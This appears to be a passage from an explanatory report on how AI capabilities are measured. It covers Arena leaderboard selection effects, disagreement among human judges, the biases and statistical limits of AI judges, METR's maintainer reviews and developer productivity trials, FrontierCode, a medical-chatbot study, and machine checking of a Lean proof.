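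Testing many versions and publishing only the highest rating can raise a score through luck alone. Suppose a company submits 27 equally good versions, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high.

Arena's operators replied that companies could not simply publish their best private score, because a released model's rating keeps changing as new votes arrive. New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, but a company still benefits from choosing the version voters like most, which the operators regarded as a legitimate use of the site. They also argued that testing more often was not unfair to other companies, because every developer could submit models. However, a small developer may have the same right as Meta to submit 27 versions but lack the money to build them. Singh and colleagues wanted a limit on the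 number of private versions.

The two sides also disagreed about the value of Arena data. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different amounts of it and raised the model's win rate on ArenaHard from 23.5% to 49.9%. The operators pointed out that ArenaHard is a separate, automatically graded benchmark. The experiment shows that a model can learn to suit questions like Arena's, but it did not measure how much this would raise the model's rating on Arena itself.

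Arena changed its policies after the Llama episode and made the style-adjusted ranking the default in 2025. Its rules let developers test unreleased models under code names, but the public ranking lists only models that people can use. These rules address the problem of a company advertising one model and releasing another, but developers can still optimise for what voters prefer.

### Carelessness, missing expertise and different standards

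Judges can disagree because some are careless, because some lack the knowledge to see a fault, or because they want different things from the work. An agreement rate such as GDPval's 71% combines all these causes, which need different remedies.

Carelessness is the easiest problem to fix. A tired judge may skip a page or click the wrong button, but different judges usually do so on different pieces. If each is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of nine will be wrong only about 2% of the time. Researchers can also pay judges for enough time and plant items with an obvious fault to identify those who aren't reading. To measure carelessness, they can give judges the same piece again some weeks later, since someone who often contradicts their own earlier verdict is unlikely to be expressing a firm opinion.

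Adding more judges does not make up for a lack of expertise. Suppose a contract contains a subtle error that makes it worthless, but 70% of non-lawyers prefer it to a sound one because it reads better. A panel of nine non-lawyers deciding by majority vote will choose the worthless contract 90% of the time. A larger panel will choose it even more often, and its members may agree closely. A short training course can teach judges to use a scoring form, but not to practise law. Evaluators can address this by recruiting people who know the field or giving judges tools for checking the work.

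Experts do not always agree, even on factual questions. Garcia and colleagues describe a study in which readers checked each sentence in summaries of hospital stays against the patient's records and gave it one of only three labels. The readers agreed 85% of the time on summaries written by a language model, but only 67% on those written by people. Garcia and colleagues suggest that checklists may help with more subjective ratings, such as preferences.

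Even careful and competent judges still disagree about what is good. Suppose 60% of managers prefer a short report and 40% a detailed one, and each manager always gives the same answer. Two managers chosen at random would agree only 52% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. Hiring more managers would give a more precise estimate of the split but would not eliminate it.

In such a case, a rubric's author can produce agreement by instructing every judge to reward brevity, which settles the question for them. This is reasonable if a company knows what its clients want. In a general test of office work, it could hide that a model suits some employers and not others, and the researchers would do better to report the disagreement.

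## Can an AI judge replace human judges?

Each comparison takes more than an hour of expert time, which gives evaluators a strong reason to let another model do the grading. An AI judge is faster and cheaper, and it can also grade future systems. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests models on the decisions of European executives, describes human evaluation as the best way to assess open-ended work. But it acknowledges that adding newer models gets harder as the original experts move on, and that different experts would produce different results.

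AI verdicts often match human ones, but a judge that is usually right can still produce a badly wrong score if most of its mistakes favour the same side.

### How an AI judge works

An AI judge follows a prompt that specifies what to grade and how. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early paper on the method, describes two main designs: pairwise comparison, as in Arena's votes, and single-answer grading, where the judge scores one answer. Pairwise comparison requires many more comparisons as models are added, since ten models form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids comparing every pair, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores may shift if the evaluator changes the judge model.

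Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (*Joules-to-GDP*, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as a pairwise judge to grade five models' work on GDPval's 220 public tasks. Software first extracted the text and page images from each file and removed anything that identified the author. The judge then received the task, its source files, a rubric and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a professional, and chose one or a tie. The researchers balanced the order so that neither side appeared first more often.

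AI judges tend to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, which is called position bias. Suppose a judge correctly picks the better answer in 60% of pairs and picks whichever came first in the other 40%. If a model's answers are better half the time but always appear first, it wins 30% of comparisons on merit and 40% through position, or 70% in total. If they appear first only half the time, its win rate falls to the correct 50%. A stricter method is to run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. The model then wins 30% and loses 30%, and the remaining 40% without a clear result shows how often the judge chose by position.

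### Length, style and a preference for AI text

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct biases that depend on the text itself. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) single out the preference for long answers as the most notable in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*. Arena's human voters share this preference, so an AI judge that imitates average human preferences may have the same bias. Research summarised by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* also found that AI judges prefer answers containing lists, regardless of quality, and rate their own output above other models' output.

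An evaluator can avoid the last bias by choosing a judge from a different company, but models may also prefer AI-written text in general. To test for this, evaluators can rewrite the human and AI texts in the same style. They can also add padding to an answer and see whether its score rises. Such tests find only the biases that someone thought to look for, and Dorner and colleagues doubt that anyone could list and correct them all.

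### How often AI judges agree with experts

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader to compare work as the experts do. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. If ties count as half an agreement for the grader too, chance would give about 56%, so the grader's margin over chance is 10 points, about two thirds of the experts' 15. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a cheaper option, not a full substitute, and do not provide its results for every public task.

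Older results from specialist fields were similar. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs in Expert Knowledge Tasks* (Szymanski et al., 2024) compared AI judges with subject experts on which of two answers was better overall. The AI judges and experts agreed 68% of the time in dietetics and 64% in mental health, where chance agreement would be about 50%. Today's models are much stronger, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges.

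In October 2026, Zeinali and colleagues checked their AI judge against human experts on 32 comparisons involving the model GLM 5.2, and the two agreed on 23 (72%). This figure treats a win and a tie as the same verdict, so it is not directly comparable with GDPval's 66%. The sample is also small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 85%. On a larger set of comparisons, any two of three AI judges (Gemini and two others) gave identical verdicts 72 to 77% of the time.

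### Why similar agreement can hide a biased score

Two judges can be equally accurate and still produce different win rates. Suppose a model's work is truly better than a professional's in 60 out of 100 comparisons, and each judge gets 80 of the 100 right. The first judge marks ten wins as losses and ten losses as wins. These mistakes cancel out, so the measured win rate is 60%, which is correct. The second judge recognises every win but also marks 20 losses as wins, perhaps because the model's reports are longer. Its measured win rate is 80%, which is 20 points too high.

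The bias depends on the balance between the two kinds of mistake:

bias = share of losses marked as wins − share of wins marked as losses

Both shares are percentages of all comparisons. For the second judge, the bias is 20% − 0% = 20 points. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 80% agreement can be wrong by as much as 20 points in either direction. If it overrates one model by 20 points and underrates another by 20, it could rank them in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 40 points apart. The best models often differ by only a point or two, so agreement alone could guarantee the right order only if it were above 99% for every model.

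This is the worst case. A bias that affects every model equally leaves the ranking unchanged, but in practice a preference for length helps some models more than others. Human experts have biases too, but theirs differ, so they may partly cancel out in a study with many experts. A single AI judge applies the same biases to every comparison, so collecting more of its verdicts does not correct them.

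The ranking can even reverse when the models under test are better than the judge. For example, suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers are used as the key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 and 15 more, so their true scores are 85 and 95. But when a model is right and the judge is wrong, the key marks the model wrong. When both are wrong, they have given the same answer, so the model gets a point. Model A therefore scores 95 and model B scores 85.

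Dorner and colleagues found a milder version of this effect on MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark. When they replaced the official answer key with Llama 3 70B's answers, the ranking of the ten leading models as of July 2024 changed considerably, even though Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly.

### King and Worthington's comparison of peer reviews

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) tested AI on peer review, in which researchers comment on a colleague's draft. They used both an AI judge and human judges to compare reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 with reviews by paid human experts.

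The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback before they submit a paper to a journal. Specialists choose the reviewers, who do not know the author's name, are well paid and may get more work if they do a good job. They are asked to read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages of constructive comments. The study used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which came to 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high. This makes the human baseline much stronger than ordinary peer review, which is unpaid and often rushed.

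Claude reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the first, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the second, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. King and Worthington wrote the custom prompt before any judging began and did not adjust it to raise the scores.

In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), the AI judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For each paper, it first decided which of seven areas were relevant, such as methods, sources, or figures and tables. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each relevant area, and scored each review from 0 to 10. A review won only if the judge preferred it both when it was shown first and when it was shown second.

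GPT-5.5 preferred Claude's review in 132 of the 134 pairs. In the other two, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. These exact counts come from EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026), which also notes, without explaining the difference, that one of the study's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134. The overall ranking was based on the reviews alone. When GPT-5.5 also had the full paper under review, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs and never preferred the human one in both orders.

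The human judges were three former editors of leading journals. Each compared ten randomly selected pairs of reviews without knowing who had written them, and they chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments (87%). If the two kinds of review were equally good, a result this strong would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. But that calculation assumes the 30 judgments were independent, and they may not have been, because the editors seem to have judged the same ten pairs.

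The difference between 87% and almost 100% does not show which judge was more accurate. If the AI review was better in every pair and editors made a random mistake 13% of the time, they would choose the AI review 87% of the time. GPT-5.5 could also have preferred some AI reviews that were worse. Thirty judgments on perhaps ten papers are too few to tell which explanation is right.

### Checks on style and mistakes

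King and Worthington tested whether GPT-5.5 favored the AI reviews only because of their style or length. They rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and, separately, compared only reviews of similar length. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage in both checks, so wording and length probably don't explain the whole result. But rewriting a review leaves its criticisms unchanged, and an AI judge may favor the kinds of criticism that AI systems tend to make. Li (2026) raises this objection in *Is AI review better than human review?*, citing researchers who argue that AI models think alike.

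A separate check counted claims in the reviews that the paper itself contradicted. Claims were judged incorrect in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) for the AI reviews and 152 of 956 (15.9%) for the human reviews. The AI reviews in this check came from the condition without web search, and King and Worthington found no invented sources in them.

This is stronger evidence than a preference, because anyone with the paper can check whether a claim about it is true. But claims that the paper could neither confirm nor contradict counted toward the total and not as errors, so a reviewer could lower their error rate by making claims too vague to check. Accurate comments may also be unimportant. Five correct comments about chart labels might be less useful than one comment about a fatal flaw in the method.

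### What the editors and the AI judge could have missed

The editors had not read the papers, so they could tell whether a review seemed thorough and constructive but could not reliably tell whether it had found the paper's main problem. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, reports doubts about whether the editors were experts in the papers' fields. He also reports criticism that a language model had generated the areas of comparison, that nobody had checked them against areas people chose independently, and that very few of the papers were qualitative. He still considers the study careful in many respects, and he uses language models to review his own drafts.

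The papers' authors might have been better judges, since they knew the work and had to act on the comments. Studies that asked authors have had mixed results. Li cites one by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. At the AI conference AAAI-26, each of 22,977 papers received an AI review alongside the human ones. Authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than the human ones, but named weak judgment of the big picture, nitpicking and wordiness as the AI reviews' main faults.

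Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally do not find AI reviews better, though the AAAI result partly contradicts this. Authors may also favour the review that gives them less work. King and Worthington cite two comparisons that also had conflicting results. Human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. But two editors at a cardiology journal, who did not know which reviews were AI-written, rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria for 40 manuscripts. Differences in models, fields and judges could all have contributed.

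The main purpose of rapidPeer is to help authors improve their papers, but King and Worthington did not measure whether the revisions did so. They also did not test whether AI reviews help editors decide what to publish, or what would happen to research if many journals relied on the same few models. They say more evidence is needed from outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. Both disclose that they help run the service, though the result is unfavorable to its human reviewers.

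The study is good evidence that Claude can write accurate reviews that experienced editors prefer when they read them. It is weaker evidence that GPT-5.5 can replace expert judges, because the people who checked its rankings looked at only a small sample and had not read the papers.

### Correcting an AI judge with a sample of expert verdicts

Evaluators can combine an AI judge with human experts. The AI judge grades everything, the experts grade a random sample, and the evaluators use that sample to correct the AI judge's total. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations instead treat the AI verdicts as ground truth or rely on rougher remedies, such as combining the results of several prompts.

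Suppose an AI judge gives a model a 70% win rate on 1,000 outputs. Experts and the AI judge then both grade another 100 outputs, chosen at random from the same kind of work. On these, the AI judge reports 72% wins and the experts report 62%. The corrected estimate is

AI win rate on the 1,000 + (expert win rate on the 100 − AI win rate on the 100) = 70% + (62% − 72%) = 60%.

The AI judge scored the shared sample 10 points too high, so the calculation subtracts 10 points from its score on the larger one. The result is 60%, rather than the experts' 62%, because the 100 shared outputs seem to have been slightly better than average. The AI judge gave them 72%, compared with 70% for the rest.

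Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The AI judge's average result equals the true win rate plus the judge's bias, and the gap on the shared sample equals that same bias on average, so subtracting the gap from the AI judge's result gives an estimate that equals the true win rate on average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes a proof that this holds for samples of any size, although any single estimate will still be off by some random amount.

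The proof assumes that the experts' verdicts are correct, so any bias in them stays in the result. It also requires the labelled sample to be random. Zhang and colleagues point out that people often confirm good outputs and leave the rest unlabelled, and a correction based only on good outputs could be badly wrong. Evaluators also have to repeat the expert grading for each model, because the AI judge may score a model that writes long reports 10 points too high and one that writes short reports 5 points too low.

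### What determines the remaining error

The corrected estimate has two sources of random error, one from each sample:

standard error = √(variance of the AI verdicts / 1,000 + variance of the gap between AI and expert verdicts / 100)

The first term is small because there are many AI verdicts. The second term depends on how many outputs the experts graded and how consistently the AI judge differed from them. In this example, many patterns of disagreement could produce a difference of 10 points.

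In the best case, the AI judge and the experts disagreed on only 10 of the 100 outputs, and the AI judge scored all 10 as wins. The standard error is then 3.3 points, compared with 4.9 points using only the experts' 100 verdicts. Adding the AI judge therefore reduces the standard error about as much as another 110 expert verdicts would.

Now suppose the AI judge and the experts disagreed on 30 outputs, close to the rate that Zeinali and colleagues found. The AI judge called 20 of them wins, and the experts called the other 10 wins. The difference is still 10 points, but the standard error rises to 5.6 points. The corrected estimate is therefore less precise than one based on the experts' verdicts alone, despite the 1,000 additional AI verdicts. Grading a million outputs with the AI judge would reduce the standard error only to 5.4 points.

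Dorner and colleagues describe a way to avoid such a loss by taking a weighted average of the corrected estimate and the experts' own result. In the second case, the best weights are about one third and two thirds, which give an estimate of 61.3% with a standard error of 4.6 points. This is as precise as about 112 expert verdicts, so the AI judge saves the evaluator about 12 hours of grading if each verdict takes an hour.

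### The limit on savings in expert labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that no correction of this kind can save more than half of the expert verdicts when the judge is no better than the model it judges. If an evaluator needs 1,000 expert verdicts for a given precision, an AI judge could reduce the number to 500 at best, however many outputs it grades. The result depends on these conditions:

- Every output either succeeds or fails, and both the experts and the AI judge give one of these two verdicts.
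- The experts grade a random sample, and their verdicts count as the truth.
- The method must be unbiased and cannot use the content of individual tasks to predict where the judge will be wrong.
- The judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

Dorner and colleagues use the last condition to express the idea that the judge is no better than the model. The condition makes most sense for tasks in which judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it, since otherwise the two rates do not measure similar abilities.

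Even an accurate AI judge may save few expert verdicts. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the judge accepts 85 of the 90 correct answers and five of the ten wrong ones. The judge is right 90% of the time, but so is a judge that accepts every answer and so provides no information. The largest share of expert verdicts that an AI judge can save equals the square of the correlation between its verdicts and the experts'. Here the square is about 0.20, so the judge saves at most about 20% of expert verdicts.

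Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. The possible savings were often well below half. With yes-or-no verdicts, they exceeded half only when the leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the proof does not depend on the choice of models. Judges that give a probability instead of a verdict save somewhat more, though the same limit applies to the weighted correction.

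These conditions are realistic for recent tests of office work. GPT-5.5 has an 84.9% rate of wins or ties on GDPval. If an AI judge agreed with the experts on only 72% of verdicts for that model, its agreement rate would be lower than the model's rate of wins or ties, so the limit would apply.

A judge can replace more expert verdicts if it is better than the model it judges. If it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum reduction in expert verdicts rises from a factor of two to a factor of four, so 250 might be enough instead of 1,000. A company could therefore use its best model to judge a cheaper one, but nobody has a stronger judge for the best model.

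Evaluators can also make judging easier than doing the task, for example by giving the judge an answer key. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys newer systems that judge work by running explicit checks instead of only reading it. Such a judge could recalculate every total in a budget, which is much easier than preparing the budget. Evaluators would still need experts to decide whether the budget suits the client, because that is not much easier than preparing it.

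## What happens when the same system is tested both ways?

A few studies have tested the same AI system with both an automated benchmark and a test involving people. The results often differ, and there are two common explanations. The benchmark may have missed part of the ability, for example if it checks that code works but not whether other programmers could maintain it. Or the human test may also have measured something else, such as how skilfully people use the system.

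Experiments can help distinguish these explanations. If a benchmark with better scoring gives the same result as the human test, the original scoring was at fault. If people get better results from the same model after some training, the problem was partly in how they used it.

### Code that passes its tests but fails review

In open-source software projects, programmers called maintainers decide which proposed changes to merge into the shared code. Benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified judge code with automated tests instead. METR has studied how often code that passes such tests would also satisfy a reviewer.

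METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a small first study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two mature projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude's code passed all the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its attempts and judged that none could be merged without further work.

The contrast between 38% and zero exaggerates the gap, because only four of the 15 attempts passed the tests. Even if half of all passing changes were good enough to merge, all four would still be unfit to merge one time in 16. The reviewers' reasons for rejecting the four are more informative. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one did not do what the task required. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average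 to fix a passing change, about a third of the time the original programmers spent on a whole task.

For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 changes by five AI models and 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged years earlier. METR did not tell them which changes came from AI. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers would merge a model's work on 34% of items, its adjusted rate is 50%.

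The adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated test score. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points, according to the appendix of METR's study. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of items and that the maintainers would have merged their work on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. By this calculation, about 40% of the passing changes were not good enough even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness, though METR summarizes the share as "roughly half".

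The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else in the project or did not fix the original problem, even though they had passed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

METR also used both sets of verdicts to estimate each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

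| Model | Time horizon according to the tests | Time horizon according to the maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These estimates are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. Both methods put Claude Sonnet 4.5 first, but GPT-5 came second on the tests and joint last in the maintainers' judgment. A company that looked only at the tests could have chosen poorly among these models.

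Part of the gap clearly reflects shortcomings in ability that the tests missed, since a project cannot use code that breaks its other features. But the review was also stricter than normal practice, because each model had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and it expects better instructions to fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study is from September 2025, so the gap may differ in size for current models.

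### When people accept more than the tests do

Automated tests can also be so strict that they give a model a lower score than a human reviewer would. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, engineers found about 82 items whose tests would reject many or all correct solutions. OpenAI has since found similar problems in another set of programming tasks. These problems arise partly because programmers write their tests to check one specific change.

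By contrast, METR's maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 items, and found only one item on which the tests had rejected a valid change. This does not contradict OpenAI's audit. One in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, METR did not choose the changes at random, and OpenAI had concentrated on items that a strong model often failed.

A benchmark can be too strict and too lenient at once. Suppose a model writes acceptable code for 50 of 100 items. If the tests reject eight of these solutions and accept 20 of the 50 unacceptable ones, the model scores 62%. The score is only 12 points too high, but the tests gave the wrong result for 28 items. Correcting only the overly strict tests would raise the score to 70%, which is 20 points too high.

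### How FrontierCode scores what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into an automated score. It released the first version of its benchmark in June 2026. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The developers also wrote the scoring criteria and decided which were blockers, the requirements a change must meet before they would merge it.

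The scoring combines several kinds of check:

- Tests check that the new code works and that the rest of the project still does. If a solution uses different names from the ones the tests expect, a language model can adapt the tests to match.
- The scoring program runs the tests that the AI agent wrote on the original code, where they should fail. A test that passes there cannot detect the problem the agent had to fix.
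- Another check makes sure that the agent changed only the files it needed to and kept the change to a reasonable size.
- An AI judge assesses style and design against the maintainer's written criteria.

A solution that fails any blocker gets zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the criteria that it meets.

One task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and an ordinary print command for the rest. The program's output was the same, so a test of that output would have passed. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The task's author had therefore made correct use of the function a blocking requirement.

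Each author also tested their own criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writing a valid but unusual solution to see whether the criteria would wrongly reject it.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October. It covers 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers, many of which test whether a model notices things that the instructions leave out. For example, if the instructions mention a bug in one place and similar code has the same bug, the model should fix both. Cognition also checked the human solutions more carefully. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, partly because reviewers found subtle faults in the merged version.

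| Model | Version 2.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 41.1% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The scores for Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon come from Anthropic's November comparison, described in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at very high effort, so the gap between their scores may partly reflect how much computing each used. But more effort does not always help. At its maximum setting, Fable cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the next setting down.

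The share of Fable's solutions that pass every blocker is at least as high as its 49.1% score, because passing solutions can still lose points for minor faults. If its passing solutions earned 85% of the available points on average, it would have passed about 58% of tasks. The score is therefore not the percentage of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

The new version separates the models better. Opus 5.5 led Kimi K3 by about 10 points on version 1.1 and leads it by about 28 on version 2.0. Small gaps are still uncertain because Artificial Analysis runs the benchmark with 132 tasks, which means a score near 50% can have a standard error as large as 4.4 points.

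FrontierCode checks for many of the faults that METR's reviewers complained about, but low scores alone do not show that it agrees with maintainers, since harder tasks also lower scores. Maintainers also have different standards. In METR's study, they rejected about a third of the changes that their own projects had merged, so another maintainer might have chosen different blockers for the same task. Outsiders cannot easily check the criteria because Cognition keeps the tasks private. A good test would compare the automated verdicts on a sample of solutions with blind reviews by maintainers who did not write the criteria.

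### Medical chatbots alone and with members of the public

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a University of Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), found a much larger gap in medicine. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with choices ranging from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

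Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The researchers also tried a cheaper substitute for human participants, a language model that played the patient and talked to the chatbot. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, about 26 points above the human result but closer to it than the models' own score. Neither simulated users nor standard tests of medical knowledge predicted how badly people would do.

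The conversations help explain why. People often left out important details, and the models named a relevant condition in only about 70% of conversations, compared with 95% when given the whole scenario. Most of the loss came afterward, because many participants did not include that condition in their answer. A simulated user is more likely to describe every symptom clearly and take in the whole reply.

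How people used the models explains most of the 60-point gap, because the models could usually identify the conditions from a full description. But a good doctor asks about symptoms a patient forgets to mention and makes sure the patient understands the advice. A chatbot that fails to do this lacks an ability that matters in medicine, and a test that gives it the whole scenario at the start cannot measure that ability. Microsoft's diagnosis study did require its system to ask questions, but the system asked about simulated cases rather than questioning members of the public.

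The 94.9% is a reasonable measure of whether these models could recognise the conditions, but a very poor measure of whether they would help someone at home decide what to do. All three models date from 2024 and newer ones are much stronger, so we cannot tell from the study how well people do with current chatbots. Finding out would take a new trial with people, since simulated users gave the wrong answer the first time.

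### METR's trial of experienced developers

METR's best-known study with human participants tested whether AI made programmers faster. Between February and June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI, and compared how long the tasks took.

Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed it had made them 20% faster (Dubach, 2026). Even experts' opinions of a tool they have just used for hours can be a worse measure than an automated score.

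Benchmarks had suggested that AI would help. At the time, the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified items without human help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, similar to the length of many tasks in the trial. Poor code quality is one likely reason the trial's results differed from the benchmarks. If a developer spends 26 minutes fixing a change that passes its tests, and longer fixing one that doesn't, they lose much of the time AI saved them.

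The trial also measured something different from the benchmarks. A model that solves half of a set of tasks alone may not save time for someone who already knows the project well, because that person has to explain the task, wait for the result and check it. Dubach estimates that writing code accounts for only 25 to 35% of software development. If it takes 30% of a developer's time, doubling the speed of coding would reduce total time by 15%. That would limit the benefit of AI, but it cannot explain why developers became slower.

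### Why the 2025 figure is out of date

The trial tested the tools of early 2025, and one participant soon doubted that the result still applied. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, this participant writes that newer models such as Claude Opus 4 needed far less guidance. The developer could believe that AI had slowed them down a few months earlier, but found it much harder to believe that it still did when the results came out.

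METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result proves that AI saved time. But the change among returning developers, from 19% more time to 18% less, is large and in the same direction as the models' progress on benchmarks.

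METR thinks the real improvement was probably larger, because people increasingly avoided working without AI. Some developers refused to take part, although METR's pay, cut from $150 to $50 an hour, may also have put them off. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

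Developers' choices about which tasks to submit can have a large effect on a trial's result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI halves the time for four of them but makes no difference to the other six. Using AI saves two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer submits only the six tasks on which AI doesn't help, the trial will show no saving.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate how much this matters. The combined data from the second trial suggest a speedup of about 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raises the estimate to 20%, but the assumptions were chosen to favour a high figure, to see how large the effect of selection could be.

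Measuring time also became harder. Some developers ran several AI agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so it was hard for them to say how long each task took. Others did different work when they had AI, such as writing more tests or documentation. This can improve the result, but in a trial that measures time, it shows up only as a longer task.

In a later survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately. The original trial supports this caution, since its developers reported a benefit while they were working more slowly. Value and speed also differ, because someone can finish more tasks that each matter less.

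The 19% slowdown is still good evidence about experienced developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew well, but it doesn't show that current tools slow programmers down. METR now says that newer models probably speed them up considerably, though nobody has a precise updated figure. METR has considered assigning each developer to work either always with AI or always without it, which would stop them from choosing which tasks to hold back. But people who dislike working without AI would then have even more reason to stay out of the study.

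## Is human feedback needed to evaluate complex capabilities?

Automated tests miss faults that people notice, and AI judges need expert verdicts to correct them, so it is tempting to conclude that complex abilities always require human evaluation. That claim can mean three quite different things:

- People must judge every output.
- People must check a sample of the outputs, and programs or AI judges can handle the rest.
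- People only have to decide what counts as success, and everything after that can be automatic.

AlphaGo Zero shows that, in games, people only have to define success and don't have to judge every output. It became stronger than any professional by playing against itself, and the rules of Go determined who won each game. People still had to choose the rules, and that choice mattered when KataGo lost to its first adversary because of how a game ends and how a program scores it.

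Most work has no rules that determine whether the result is right. How much human judgment an evaluation needs depends on whether a rule or an event decides who is right, experts have to decide and may be wrong, or even experts can't reliably tell.

### Checking a proof by computer

Mathematicians used to depend on expert readers to check proofs. A computer can now do much of this checking if the author writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's core program, the kernel, accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and from steps it has already accepted.

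On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. It has 17 million lines. Reading it at ten seconds per line would take about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checking program accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes.

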